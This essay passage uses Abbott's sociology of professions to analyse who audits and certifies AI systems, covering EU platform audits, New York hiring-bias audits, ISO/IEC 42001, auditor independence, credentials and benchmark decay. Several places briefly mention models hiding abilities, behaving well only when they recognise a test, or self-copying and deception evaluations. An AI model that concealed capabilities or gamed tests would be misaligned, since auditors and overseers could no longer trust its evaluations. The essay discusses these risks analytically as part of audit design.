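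One reason was that the act requires auditors to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", a term that accountants had spent decades developing with regulators. Terzis and colleagues consider it close to meaningless for open-ended social questions. Another reason was a sentence, added to the detailed rules after the first draft, that allows a platform's financial auditor to audit its compliance with the act as well. Terzis and colleagues doubted that a Big Four firm would readily publish a negative report on a client as valuable as Google or Meta.

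Terzis and colleagues were mostly right about who would get the work. The reports that platforms began publishing in late 2024 name EY as the auditor for Google and Meta, and KPMG for TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a start-up that Terzis and colleagues had mentioned. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) quotes an auditor who had feared that only the largest firms would be able to meet the requirements, and who thought this was "pretty much what's happened so far with that market."

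The prediction about leniency is harder to judge. Several of the first reports found that a platform had failed to meet particular duties, but an auditor can criticize a platform and still avoid the hardest questions. Under the rules, the platform proposes the benchmarks for its own audit, and an auditor who would have chosen better ones can say so and still give a positive conclusion. Auditors can also leave out anything they consider impossible to audit, as long as they explain why. An auditor might check carefully whether a platform answers users' complaints on time, then decline to say whether its recommendations are damaging an election.

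The auditor's opinion is less final than a certificate that a court must accept, because the European Commission can still reach its own verdict. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros after investigating the platform's paid blue checkmarks, its register of advertisements and its treatment of researchers who wanted data.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires much less. Since July 2023 the city has been able to penalise employers that use such a tool without a recent bias audit by an independent auditor. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares the rates at which the tool selects people from different groups, but the law doesn't require any particular score. The 85 per cent figure for the imaginary hiring assistant was an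 impact ratio.

Several people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought this ratio a poor measure of the harm a tool can do. It does not measure accuracy, for instance. A tool that chose candidates at random would treat men and women almost equally but would be useless. Other interviewees were more favourable because the law at least got employers used to the idea of an audit.

Few employers have published a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only if a tool largely replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has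 decided its tool isn't covered, or is breaking the law.

Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. An audit requirement creates little work for auditors if employers have little reason to fear ignoring it.

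*Auditing Work* (2024), an earlier study by Lara Groves and others, is based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved with the New York law. The interviewees described difficulty getting data from employers and the companies that sell the tools, and disagreed widely about who was a legitimate auditor. The law's vague definitions left auditors and their clients to decide much of what it meant in practice. The study concluded that the law hadn't established an effective system of auditing.

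The two laws fit what Abbott says about inference. Checking whether a huge platform meets all its obligations takes judgment and a large staff, and that work went mostly to big firms. New York's ratio is simple arithmetic once the auditor has the data, so a small specialist can calculate it as well as EY can, and so can many people who aren't auditors. But the laws also differ in size, penalties and the kind of company they cover, so these two cases can't show that the need for inference decided who got the work.

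### A certified company and an uncertified model

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish two standards that auditors can already use for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews that control how it builds or uses AI. The standard requires the organisation to assess risks, decide how to treat them, keep records and correct faults. It doesn't set a maximum rate of dangerous answers or a test that every model must pass.

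A certification body checks the organisation against the standard, typically with a full audit every three years and shorter visits in between. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out the skills these bodies' auditors need and how audits must be run. It builds on older rules for certifying management systems, which forbid a certifier from consulting on a system it certifies. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, can examine the certifier. Neither the certifier nor the accreditation body has to establish that a particular model is safe.

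A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may keep a valid certificate after releasing a new model that is much better at breaking into computer networks, if it assessed the risk, recorded its reasons and followed its own procedures. The certifier does not promise that the company will make good decisions. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received a certificate under this standard, which is some evidence of orderly management. A hospital couldn't use the certificate to choose between two Claude models, because it covers the company that made both.

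Groves and colleagues interviewed practitioners who made a related complaint about how little the standard requires. One auditor pointed out that a company could satisfy some of the criteria with a tiny effort or an enormous one: "If I could build a Walmart between the two, then it's not really useful." For example, a certifier who checks only whether an impact assessment exists would accept two careless pages or the work of several months.

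This objection is weaker against a certifier who uses her judgment and rejects the two careless pages. But two certifiers might apply the same standard differently, which also worried the interviewees. One interviewee compared AI standards with building codes, which eventually defined exactly what counts as a triple-glazed window, though windows change slowly enough for such a definition to last.

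ISO/IEC 42001 resembles the accountants' approach to environmental audit. It replaces a question about a model with one about management, which a wider range of auditors can answer. This is a sensible way to check whether anyone was responsible for fixing a known fault, but the public may take the certificate as a judgement about the model itself. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools had to be certified before going on sale.

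### What each group brings to an AI safety audit

Accounting firms and specialist evaluators could examine an AI company, while standards bodies write criteria for others to apply. The table roughly compares the three and groups certification bodies with the standards bodies whose rules they use.

| Group | Skill | Independence | Liability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Checking records, controls and claims in large organisations. They have to hire or borrow expertise in AI | Many other clients, but consulting work can create conflicts | Enough money to pay damages, and existing professional discipline | Companies are used to showing them confidential records |
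| Specialist evaluators | Discovering what a model can do and whether it behaves differently when tested | Few possible clients, and often dependent on them for access | One large lawsuit could put them out of business | Sometimes deep, but each negotiates its own terms |
| Standards and certification bodies | Writing general requirements and checking management against them | The certifier can't advise on the system it certifies, but the client usually selects and pays it | A certifier can lose its accreditation. The bodies that write standards rarely answer for a bad certificate | Management records and interviews, seldom the inside of a model |

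Specialist evaluators have the strongest claim to the skill that is hardest to replace, but they are very few. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full time at organisations devoted to evaluating the safety of the most capable models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. A Big Four firm could easily assign more people than that to a single bank, but it would find it harder to recruit people who know how a model might hide an ability.

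Specialists' skills also influence what they look for. Terzis and colleagues observe that METR tested whether a model could copy itself and obtain money, Apollo looked for deception, and a commercial tool called Fiddler Auditor focused on matters such as fairness and privacy. The people behind each could sincerely believe they had tested the most important risks. A company that chooses its own specialist can therefore influence the result without asking anyone to alter a finding.

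Liability gives large accounting firms a less obvious advantage, because they can absorb the risk of being sued. Brundage and colleagues fear that small auditors could face damages far larger than their fees, for example if an AI company sued over an honest report that caused its share price to fall. Small auditors might therefore refuse to examine the riskiest models. The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a law that protects auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. It would have to be narrow enough that an injured person could still sue the AI company or the auditor. Without such protection, a specialist might have to work for a large firm, even if the specialist knows much more.

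A partnership is the obvious solution, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it. A large professional services firm could hire specialists as subcontractors, or several organisations could form a consortium. One lead auditor would coordinate the work and take responsibility for the conclusion. This would combine the firm's capacity and insurance with the specialists' knowledge.

Accounting already has a version of this arrangement. The lead auditor of a multinational company relies on other auditors to examine parts of the business in other countries. Terzis and colleagues cite research showing that lead auditors struggle to supervise them, even when they all do financial audits and belong to the same international network. An accountant supervising a team that studies a model's internal workings would have a harder job. If the team reported a serious danger, she might not know enough to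 resist a client who told her the result was unimportant. The specialists would also have a reason to stay on good terms with her, since she could offer them the next contract.

Disclosure could make this less likely. The European rules require the audit report to include the contract between auditor and platform and to identify the staff responsible. Terzis and colleagues want regulators to use this information to check whether a team has the right mix of skills, and to require auditors to list any documents a company refused to provide. For an AI safety audit, publishing the specialists' own conclusions beside the lead auditor's would also help a buyer see whether she had softened them.

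### Who should have a credential

There is no accepted qualification for this work yet. For *Going pro?*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 auditors, model evaluators and people involved in standards or training between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees broadly agreed that an audit requires technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. Since hardly anyone is expert in all three, they preferred teams of specialists to individual generalists. Someone who understands housing discrimination, for instance, might see how to test a tool that allocates homes when a better programmer wouldn't.

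The interviewees agreed much less about who should certify the auditors, and many suggested their own organisation. They also gave conflicting answers about who should write the standards, and again several put themselves forward. Fifteen people can't represent a whole industry, and some of them sell training or certificates. But for a study of Abbott's theory, their self-interest is part of the evidence, because they were making the kind of claims he describes.

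Without waiting for agreement, BABL AI and ForHumanity have begun training and certifying AI auditors, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals has introduced a certificate in AI governance. Clients may not be able to tell which certificates require real ability. If experienced auditors see no reason to take an examination, a certificate could come to suggest that its holder is a beginner rather than an expert.

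Groves and colleagues recommend certificates in separate tracks. One person might qualify in technical testing and another in law, and either could later add a qualification for a field such as healthcare. Governments would issue the certificates or accredit the organisations that do. The researchers compare this with privacy work, where people can practise without a certificate but often collect several as they specialise. Separate tracks should reduce the risk that someone with a general certificate approves a medical system they don't understand. They would also divide each audit, so someone would still have to combine the parts into one conclusion.

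Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter scheme for auditing the companies with the most capable models. Every accredited auditor would need basic knowledge of AI, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements for subjects such as biological risk or information security. Organisations could also gain accreditation, based on their staff and quality control. The proposal rests mainly on lessons from other industries and a review of current AI testing, not on a trial showing that accredited auditors do better. Its first author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes this kind of audit.

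Under this scheme, people without accreditation could take part in limited roles, such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to recruit university researchers, including graduate students, who have many of the right skills and could use the extra income. They would also let someone who had recently left an AI company work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, but not lead the audit. *Going pro?* recommends involving outsiders earlier in the process, by having standards bodies consult trade unions and groups that represent people affected by AI.

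This division follows the line Abbott draws between a profession and a craft. A graduate student might devise the test that exposes a model's worst fault, but an accredited auditor would decide how the fault affected the audit's conclusion. The arrangement is reasonable when the field is short of people, and it gives the student a way to learn. It also gives the auditor credit for work she may not understand. Accreditation would therefore need to test whether she can recognise a good technical argument, as well as whether she knows audit procedure.

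A credential has little value if nobody can take it away. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. Its board would have significant representation from outside the AI and audit industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members. The body would have more power over the occupation than any single auditor because it could decide what counts as competent work, so accountants, evaluators and AI companies would all have good reason to seek influence over it.

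### When the company pays its own auditor

The main argument for an outside auditor is that an AI company has an interest in passing its own model. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, she has an interest in passing it too. Groves and colleagues define an audit as third-party if the auditor has no contract with the company, and second-party if she does. On this definition, many of the audits that companies advertise as third-party are second-party, although Groves and colleagues admit that the distinction often blurs in practice.

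Enron is the standard warning about auditors who depend on their clients for income. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and slightly more from other services. An auditor in that position can compromise an audit without taking a bribe, just by giving a valued client the benefit of the doubt several times.

Better evidence comes from an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a trial with 473 factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In one group, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Later, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

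The ordinary auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for one kind of air pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. This is strong evidence that the way companies hire auditors can ruin an audit, and that regulators can fix it. Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Measuring a chimney's emissions a second time is also much easier than rechecking whether a model has hidden an ability.

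Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment shouldn't depend on the result, but they recognise that this doesn't stop her from worrying about her next contract. At the two highest of their four levels of assurance, they would require someone other than the company being audited to pay. Who that should be is still an open question, and they wanted progress on it by the end of 2026.

Insurers are one possibility, because an insurer that covers an AI company's losses wants to know the real risk, and a flattering report could cost it a great deal. But it cares mainly about losses it has agreed to cover, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI. An insurer might also give too little weight to a disaster large enough to bankrupt it. Two contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for the AI Underwriting Company, which may have made the group more aware of what insurers can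 offer, and perhaps more hopeful about it.

Banks and hospitals that buy AI could pay instead, since they would rely on the result. But each would prefer to let another customer pay and then read the report, so they might buy fewer audits than they need. A levy on all AI companies avoids this problem, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that even a small one could pay for many more audits. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit costs 300,000 to 600,000 dollars and a more thorough one a million or more. For a company with annual sales of 500 million dollars, even a 600,000-dollar audit is only about 0.1 per cent of revenue, so the companies could afford it.

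Another common safeguard limits how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. In other fields the limit is often 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these figures suit AI, because so few companies build the most capable models. An evaluator who worked only for such companies would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15 per cent. A Big Four firm would easily meet the limit because it has many clients in other industries.

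Such a rule would therefore help accounting firms win the work, even though it is meant only to protect independence. It would also miss some of large firms' business ties. Terzis and colleagues point out that KPMG has a multibillion-dollar agreement to use Microsoft's technology. An audit fee might be tiny compared with such a partnership. A rule that counted all business between the auditor and the company it audits would be fairer to the specialists and harder for a large firm to satisfy.

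Who chooses the auditor probably matters as much as who pays. If a levy funded the audit but the company could still choose its auditor from a list, auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. If a regulator assigned the auditor and set the fee, the company could pay without gaining much influence. The regulator would then need to know which auditors were competent, and it might favour firms that had served it before. Under the Illinois law, the AI company both chooses and pays the auditor.

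## How new tasks and new tools reopen old boundaries

Two occupations can divide their work peacefully for decades, then start fighting over it again because the work has changed. Abbott uses the term "disturbance" for a change that creates, destroys or reshapes a task. New technology is the most familiar kind, but Nnona collects others from Abbott's book and elsewhere. The American temperance movement took the problem of drink away from doctors. Advances in anatomy in the late eighteenth century helped surgeons, who ranked well below physicians at the time. A British law of 1844 made it easier to form companies. Many of the new companies went bankrupt, and accountants eventually won the job of winding them up.

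A disturbance usually spreads from one occupation to the next. Suppose a country introduces an income tax:

1. The law creates a task, because people need help working out what they owe.
2. Accountants move in, since they already know their clients' books.
3. Tax pays better than ordinary bookkeeping, so the accountants give bookkeeping less attention and their hold on it loosens.
4. Bookkeepers take it up, and somebody else can now claim whatever the bookkeepers used to do.

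The chain can also begin with a loss, when a machine takes over a group's old work and its members look for something else.

Abbott adapted this idea from Harrison White, an American sociologist who studied how clergymen moved between posts. In *Chains of Opportunity* (1970), White tracked vacancies as well as ministers. When a minister retires, his church often hires a replacement from another church, which then needs a new minister. The chain ends when a church hires someone newly ordained or abolishes the post. A minister's career therefore depends a good deal on where posts open, however talented he is. Abbott thought that professions, similarly, often grow because a neighbouring profession has left some work undefended.

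Nnona describes three ways Abbott softened White's model. White's ministers wait for a vacancy, but a profession can create one by driving a rival out. In a strict vacancy model, the movement continues until someone from outside fills the last post, whereas a profession can absorb new work itself, for example by training more members. The effects also fade with distance, so an income tax matters a lot to lawyers and hardly at all to dentists. These changes are sensible, because a profession can hold several tasks at once, while a minister usually has one church. But they make the model harder to test, because Abbott's chains can start almost anywhere and stop after one step, whereas White could count the moves in his.

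### Personal problems in America

The main historical case in Abbott's book concerns personal problems, such as lasting unhappiness, worry and quarrels at home. In the mid-nineteenth century, Americans didn't think of these as a separate kind of problem that needed its own expert. They might talk to a minister, a family doctor or a lawyer, depending on what seemed to be wrong. The minister had perhaps the broadest claim, since he already visited the sick and the bereaved, but he had little theory of unhappiness itself and treated it mainly as an occasion to bring someone closer to God.

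After the Civil War, neurologists could offer a diagnosis and a treatment for nervous complaints, for which ministers could offer comfort. Some of these neurologists had treated soldiers with damaged nerves during the war. In 1869 George Beard popularised the diagnosis of neurasthenia, or nervous exhaustion, which he blamed on the pace of modern life. Silas Weir Mitchell became famous in the 1870s for a cure that consisted of weeks of bed rest and heavy feeding. Industry and the growth of cities had changed how many people lived, and plenty of them had complaints that fitted the diagnosis.

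The neurologists' hold on this work was weak, however, because they never found the nerve damage that their diagnosis implied, and rest didn't help everyone. Psychiatrists took over much of it between about 1900 and 1930. Sigmund Freud lectured in Massachusetts in 1909, and more American doctors were coming to accept psychological explanations of nervousness. Psychiatrists also had good reason to want new patients, since many worked in remote mental hospitals where few people recovered. They argued that treating mild nervousness would prevent insanity, and this argument helped them move from hospitals into private practice.

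In his dissertation, Abbott estimated that at least 31 per cent of American psychiatrists were in private practice by 1930, and another historian puts the figure at almost half. Many of those still in hospitals were young doctors who wanted a few years' experience before opening an office. This is the third step of the chain, in which a group that takes on new work loses some control over its old work.

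The clergy tried to win back some of this work. In 1906 Elwood Worcester, the rector of Emmanuel Church in Boston, began offering psychotherapy there with his colleague Samuel McComb and several doctors. Worcester, McComb and one of the doctors, Isador Coriat, wrote *Religion and Medicine* (1908). Many other doctors objected to the project. *Mental Healing and the Emmanuel Movement*, a journal review from the time, discussed it partly as a "propagandist movement for the Church". The project faded within a few years, and its founders had already conceded a good deal by offering psychological treatment in a church with doctors' help. From the 1920s, some ministers trained in mental hospitals and adopted psychiatry's account of the people they counselled.

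Psychiatrists soon had more work than they could handle because the Second World War increased the demand for treatment. In the late 1940s the federal government began paying to train psychologists, psychiatric social workers and nurses as well as psychiatrists. Psychologists in mental hospitals had mostly tested patients and done research, but after the war many became therapists. From the 1950s, psychiatrists also had new drugs that psychologists and social workers couldn't legally prescribe, which gave psychiatrists a reason to leave more of the talk therapy to them.

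By rough counts, the number of psychologists in the United States more than doubled between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, from about 34,000 to 78,000, while the number of psychiatrists hardly changed, at 37,000 to 39,000. Over the same period, the total number of mental health professionals grew from almost 170,000 to about 245,000, and the share who were psychiatrists fell from 22 to 16 per cent.

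Before he wrote the book, Abbott had warned against reading this history as a single task passing between professions. *Religion, Psychiatry, and Problems of Everyday Life* (Abbott, 1980) used American evidence from 1875 to 1935 to dispute the common view that psychiatrists inherited these problems from the clergy. Other professionals had already handled many of them in the nineteenth century, and psychiatry was too small to have displaced the clergy on any scale until after the Second World War. The early clergy had also seen everyday troubles as aids to salvation, not as problems to solve for their own sake. When later ministers tried to solve them, they used theories that psychiatry had inspired.

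People also kept taking their personal problems to ministers. *Pastoral Counseling and Mental Health* cites a national survey, published in 1960, in which one American in seven had sought professional help with a personal problem. Of these, 42 per cent had gone to a clergyman, 29 per cent to a family doctor, and 18 per cent to a psychiatrist or psychologist. Christianity Today's *Focus for Pastoral Counseling* (1970) described a questionnaire given to seven groups of clergy. Five of the groups thought others, such as psychologists and psychiatrists, were better qualified to help disturbed people. Six thought the purpose of counselling was to develop insight, which the article treats as a Freudian idea.

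Ministers still saw more troubled people than anyone else did, long after psychiatrists had begun to define the trouble. Abbott's account holds up well as a history of who defined the problem, but it is less reliable as a history of who did the work. Describing the change as a vacancy chain makes it easy to confuse the two.

### Lawyers against accounting firms

At the end of the twentieth century, American lawyers thought they were about to lose some of their work to accountants. The dispute was over multidisciplinary practice, in which lawyers and other professionals work as partners and sell legal services together. Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's model rules effectively forbids this by barring lawyers from sharing fees with nonlawyers. The big accounting firms wanted the rule changed. They had already made progress in countries such as France and Spain, where the legal profession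 was more fragmented.

Most commentators gave a simple explanation, that accountants were earning less from audits and wanted the lawyers' clients. Nnona doesn't dispute this, but uses Abbott's theory to ask why the lawyers were so vulnerable. One disturbance was a change in what clients respected. Lawyers had relied on good character and family connections, but business clients had come to value efficiency, which accountants could more easily claim to offer. Thirty-seven consumer groups supported the accountants.

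Software was another disturbance, because it turned some legal work into a product. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that a company was practising law without a licence by selling a program with templates for more than 100 legal documents. The Texas legislature then changed the law to allow such programs, and an appeals court lifted the ban on selling the company's program. Nnona thinks the main effect of cases like this was psychological, because once people had seen a computer produce a will, they could more easily imagine doing without a lawyer for other things.

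Accountants also had far more practice than lawyers at changing their work. When British companies learned to avoid bankruptcy, the accountants turned to auditing. They later added tax, management consulting and computer systems, and took over cost accounting from industrial engineers. Lawyers had a large, comfortable territory and seldom needed to expand it. Nnona points out that accounting rules differ from country to country, and so rejects the explanation that accounting spreads abroad more easily because numbers are the same everywhere. He adds that medicine is also much the same everywhere, yet doctors never built worldwide firms.

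This history is less persuasive because the lawyers won. In July 2000 a commission of the American Bar Association recommended allowing multidisciplinary firms, and the association's House of Delegates rejected the recommendation the same month. Even so, by June 2001 committees in eleven states and the District of Columbia had approved the idea. Then the Enron scandal damaged the accountants' credibility. By April 2003 only seven jurisdictions were still taking steps towards approval, and twenty-five states had rejected the idea.

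American lawyers therefore lost more confidence than work. Nnona explains well why some of them were ready to accept almost any compromise that kept lawyers in control, but the weakness he describes would explain a defeat even better. A disturbance can ruin the invading occupation as easily as the one under attack. In this case, a scandal in the accountants' own main business stopped them, and lawyers had not caused it through better abstract knowledge.

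### A task without clear edges

Abbott's model fits AI certification reasonably well, although he never applied it there. Few people needed an opinion on the safety of general-purpose models until hospitals and banks began to buy them. New audit laws have since turned some of that need into paid work. Accountants and specialist evaluators are moving into this work, but neither group has firm control of it, and in practice the AI companies still make most of the decisions.

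In Abbott's chain, newcomers also leave old work behind. METR is small, and while its researchers are working inside Anthropic, they can't design tests for everyone else. If the chain works as Abbott describes, universities, government institutes or smaller evaluators should take up some of that work. A large accounting firm can hire more people, so its arrival may not open a vacancy.

The people who want to certify AI are still arguing about what the job includes, so "vacancy", which suggests a post that exists before anyone applies for it, doesn't quite fit. In *Ecologies of boundaries*, Blok, Lindstrøm and colleagues (2019) have a better term for this stage, "proto-jurisdiction", meaning an emerging area of work that no profession has yet made its own. They compare three examples from Denmark: water-related climate adaptation, lifestyle disease prevention, and innovation management.

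A city that expects heavier rain could widen its sewers, which would favour engineers, or build parks that hold floodwater, which would favour landscape architects. A doctor and a dietitian might both claim the work of preventing diabetes. Innovation management has even less of an established profession to start from. Blok and colleagues identify three ways that groups in these areas draw boundaries with one another. They also connect Abbott's linked ecologies to how people interact at work.

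An evaluator can draw the same kind of boundary in a report, for example by telling an AI company that she measures what a model can do but doesn't advise on whether to release it. She may only mean to be careful, but if most evaluators did the same, clients would get used to asking someone else for the verdict, and evaluators could lose the right to give it before any legislature had considered the question. An auditor who then offered an opinion on the release would seem to be filling a gap that the evaluators had helped to create.

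The comparison has limits. Blok and colleagues chose areas that were already emerging, so we can't use their cases to estimate how many proto-jurisdictions grow into professions and how many disappear. The cases also all come from one small country.

### Tests that wear out

Specialist evaluators' instruments can stop working within months, a problem that surgeons and tax accountants rarely face. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR put this at about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

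Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. To find out that a task takes 40 hours, somebody has to pay a skilled person for a week, and one person's time isn't a very good estimate. By the time the tasks are ready, they may be too easy for a newer model.

Coding tests have become less useful in other ways. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks (fixed sets of problems for comparing models). One was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had helped to create two years earlier. In February the company published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

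The faulty tests had always been there, but they mattered less when models failed mainly because of their own mistakes. As models improved, the faulty tests caused a larger share of the remaining failures, so buyers could learn less from a higher score about which model was better at programming.

In Abbott's terms, a test that stops being useful is a small disturbance that destroys one piece of work and creates another. Someone whose expertise is running a particular benchmark loses her advantage when people stop using it. A researcher who understands why tests generally stop measuring what they used to can design the replacement, so this turnover should favour groups with more abstract knowledge.

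OpenAI decided that a test its own models had taken was no longer useful, which also raises the question of who may make that decision. Its reasons look good, and it published them, but another company could drop a test that embarrassed it and give similar-sounding reasons. If everyone accepted one evaluator's judgment about when to drop a test, that evaluator would have a good deal of control over the task of evaluating models, even if other people ran the tests.

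### When AI does the evaluator's work

AI models have also begun to do some of the research themselves. A study reported in August 2026 examined automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that work on making other models behave as their designers intend. It used ten target failures and compared the systems with 28 human researchers. The paper presents the comparison cautiously, and caution is warranted because ten failures are a small sample of what can go wrong with a model. A researcher given a failure to work on also skips a difficult part of an evaluator's job, which is noticing that something is a failure in the first place.

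Even so, evaluators already lean on such help, as METR did in its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident.

Nnona suggested in 2006, as a rule of thumb, that machines can most easily take over the work of occupations with a narrow field and highly formal knowledge. He put accountants and pharmacists in this group, and thought lawyers, doctors and clergy were safer because they also rely on general insight into people. Twenty years later, models can write a legal brief or a sermon, so his claim about the safer occupations looks weaker than his claim about the exposed ones.

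Some of an evaluator's work, such as sending a model a thousand requests and counting the harmful answers, is formal enough to automate. Deciding which requests would reveal a danger, and whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, takes more judgment. Abbott's chain suggests that evaluators will give up the counting and move towards this second kind of work, much as accountants gave up routine bookkeeping.

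Senior evaluators probably learned to judge tests by running a great many of them. If software does all the routine work, their successors may not get the chance to learn. It also matters who owns the software. An outside evaluator who rents her testing system from the company she examines is not really independent unless she can check its results some other way.

Radiologists have faced a similar threat for longer, and they disagree about how serious it is. In *The AI of the Beholder*, Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta (2024) studied people working in radiology in England's National Health Service, including front-line staff, people in hybrid roles, and people who worked at the level of the field as a whole. The front-line staff saw AI as an intruder that threatened their control over their tasks. Others thought it complemented or even extended their role.

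Scarbrough and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different jobs people did within the profession. Each group considered how AI would affect the professional and the client together, and that relationship differed from job to job. The researchers also cite Stephen Barley's 1986 study of CT scanners, in which radiologists at different hospitals reacted differently to the same new machine. They think AI goes further than most earlier machines because a system that reads scans raises doubts about the expertise at the centre of a profession's work, while the scanner led to disputes at the edges.

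The study covers people's beliefs about AI, not its effects on their jobs, so the front-line staff may turn out to be wrong. It still usefully corrects Abbott, who usually writes as though a profession pursues a single interest. An evaluator who runs tests and a director who represents the same organisation on a standards committee could react to automated testing in opposite ways. If the director speaks for evaluators in public, outsiders may hear that evaluators welcome the change.

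### Prediction and hindsight

The 2019 reviewer of Abbott said it was an open question whether the theory could help predict the future, since it had succeeded only in explaining the past. The reviewer did guess that artificial intelligence might soon threaten occupations' control of the harder problems of managing information.

One difficulty is that people tend to discover a vacancy after someone has filled it. When psychotherapists took over personal problems, it seemed obvious that the clergy's hold had been weak. If the clergy had kept control, someone could have attributed their strong hold to their weekly contact with the whole parish. To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher would have to measure a group's hold before the disturbance. For AI, she might ask a few hundred hospitals now whose opinion they would accept on a model's safety, then ask again after a new law or a bad accident.

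The model supports some testable predictions. Routine testing should pass from specialist evaluators to software or cheaper staff. The specialists should then move into neighbouring work, such as writing standards or advising insurers, and put pressure on the people already doing it. If the evaluators lost the routine tests and their organisations shrank without anyone moving into other work, the predicted chain of displacement would have failed in a case that ought to suit the model.

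Nobody could use Abbott's model to predict whether accountants or evaluators will sign most AI safety certificates in 2030. Someone who applied it to American lawyers in 1999 would have had good reason to expect the accounting firms to win, because they had the experience, the money and the more fashionable values. To predict otherwise, that person would have needed to know about Enron's accounts.
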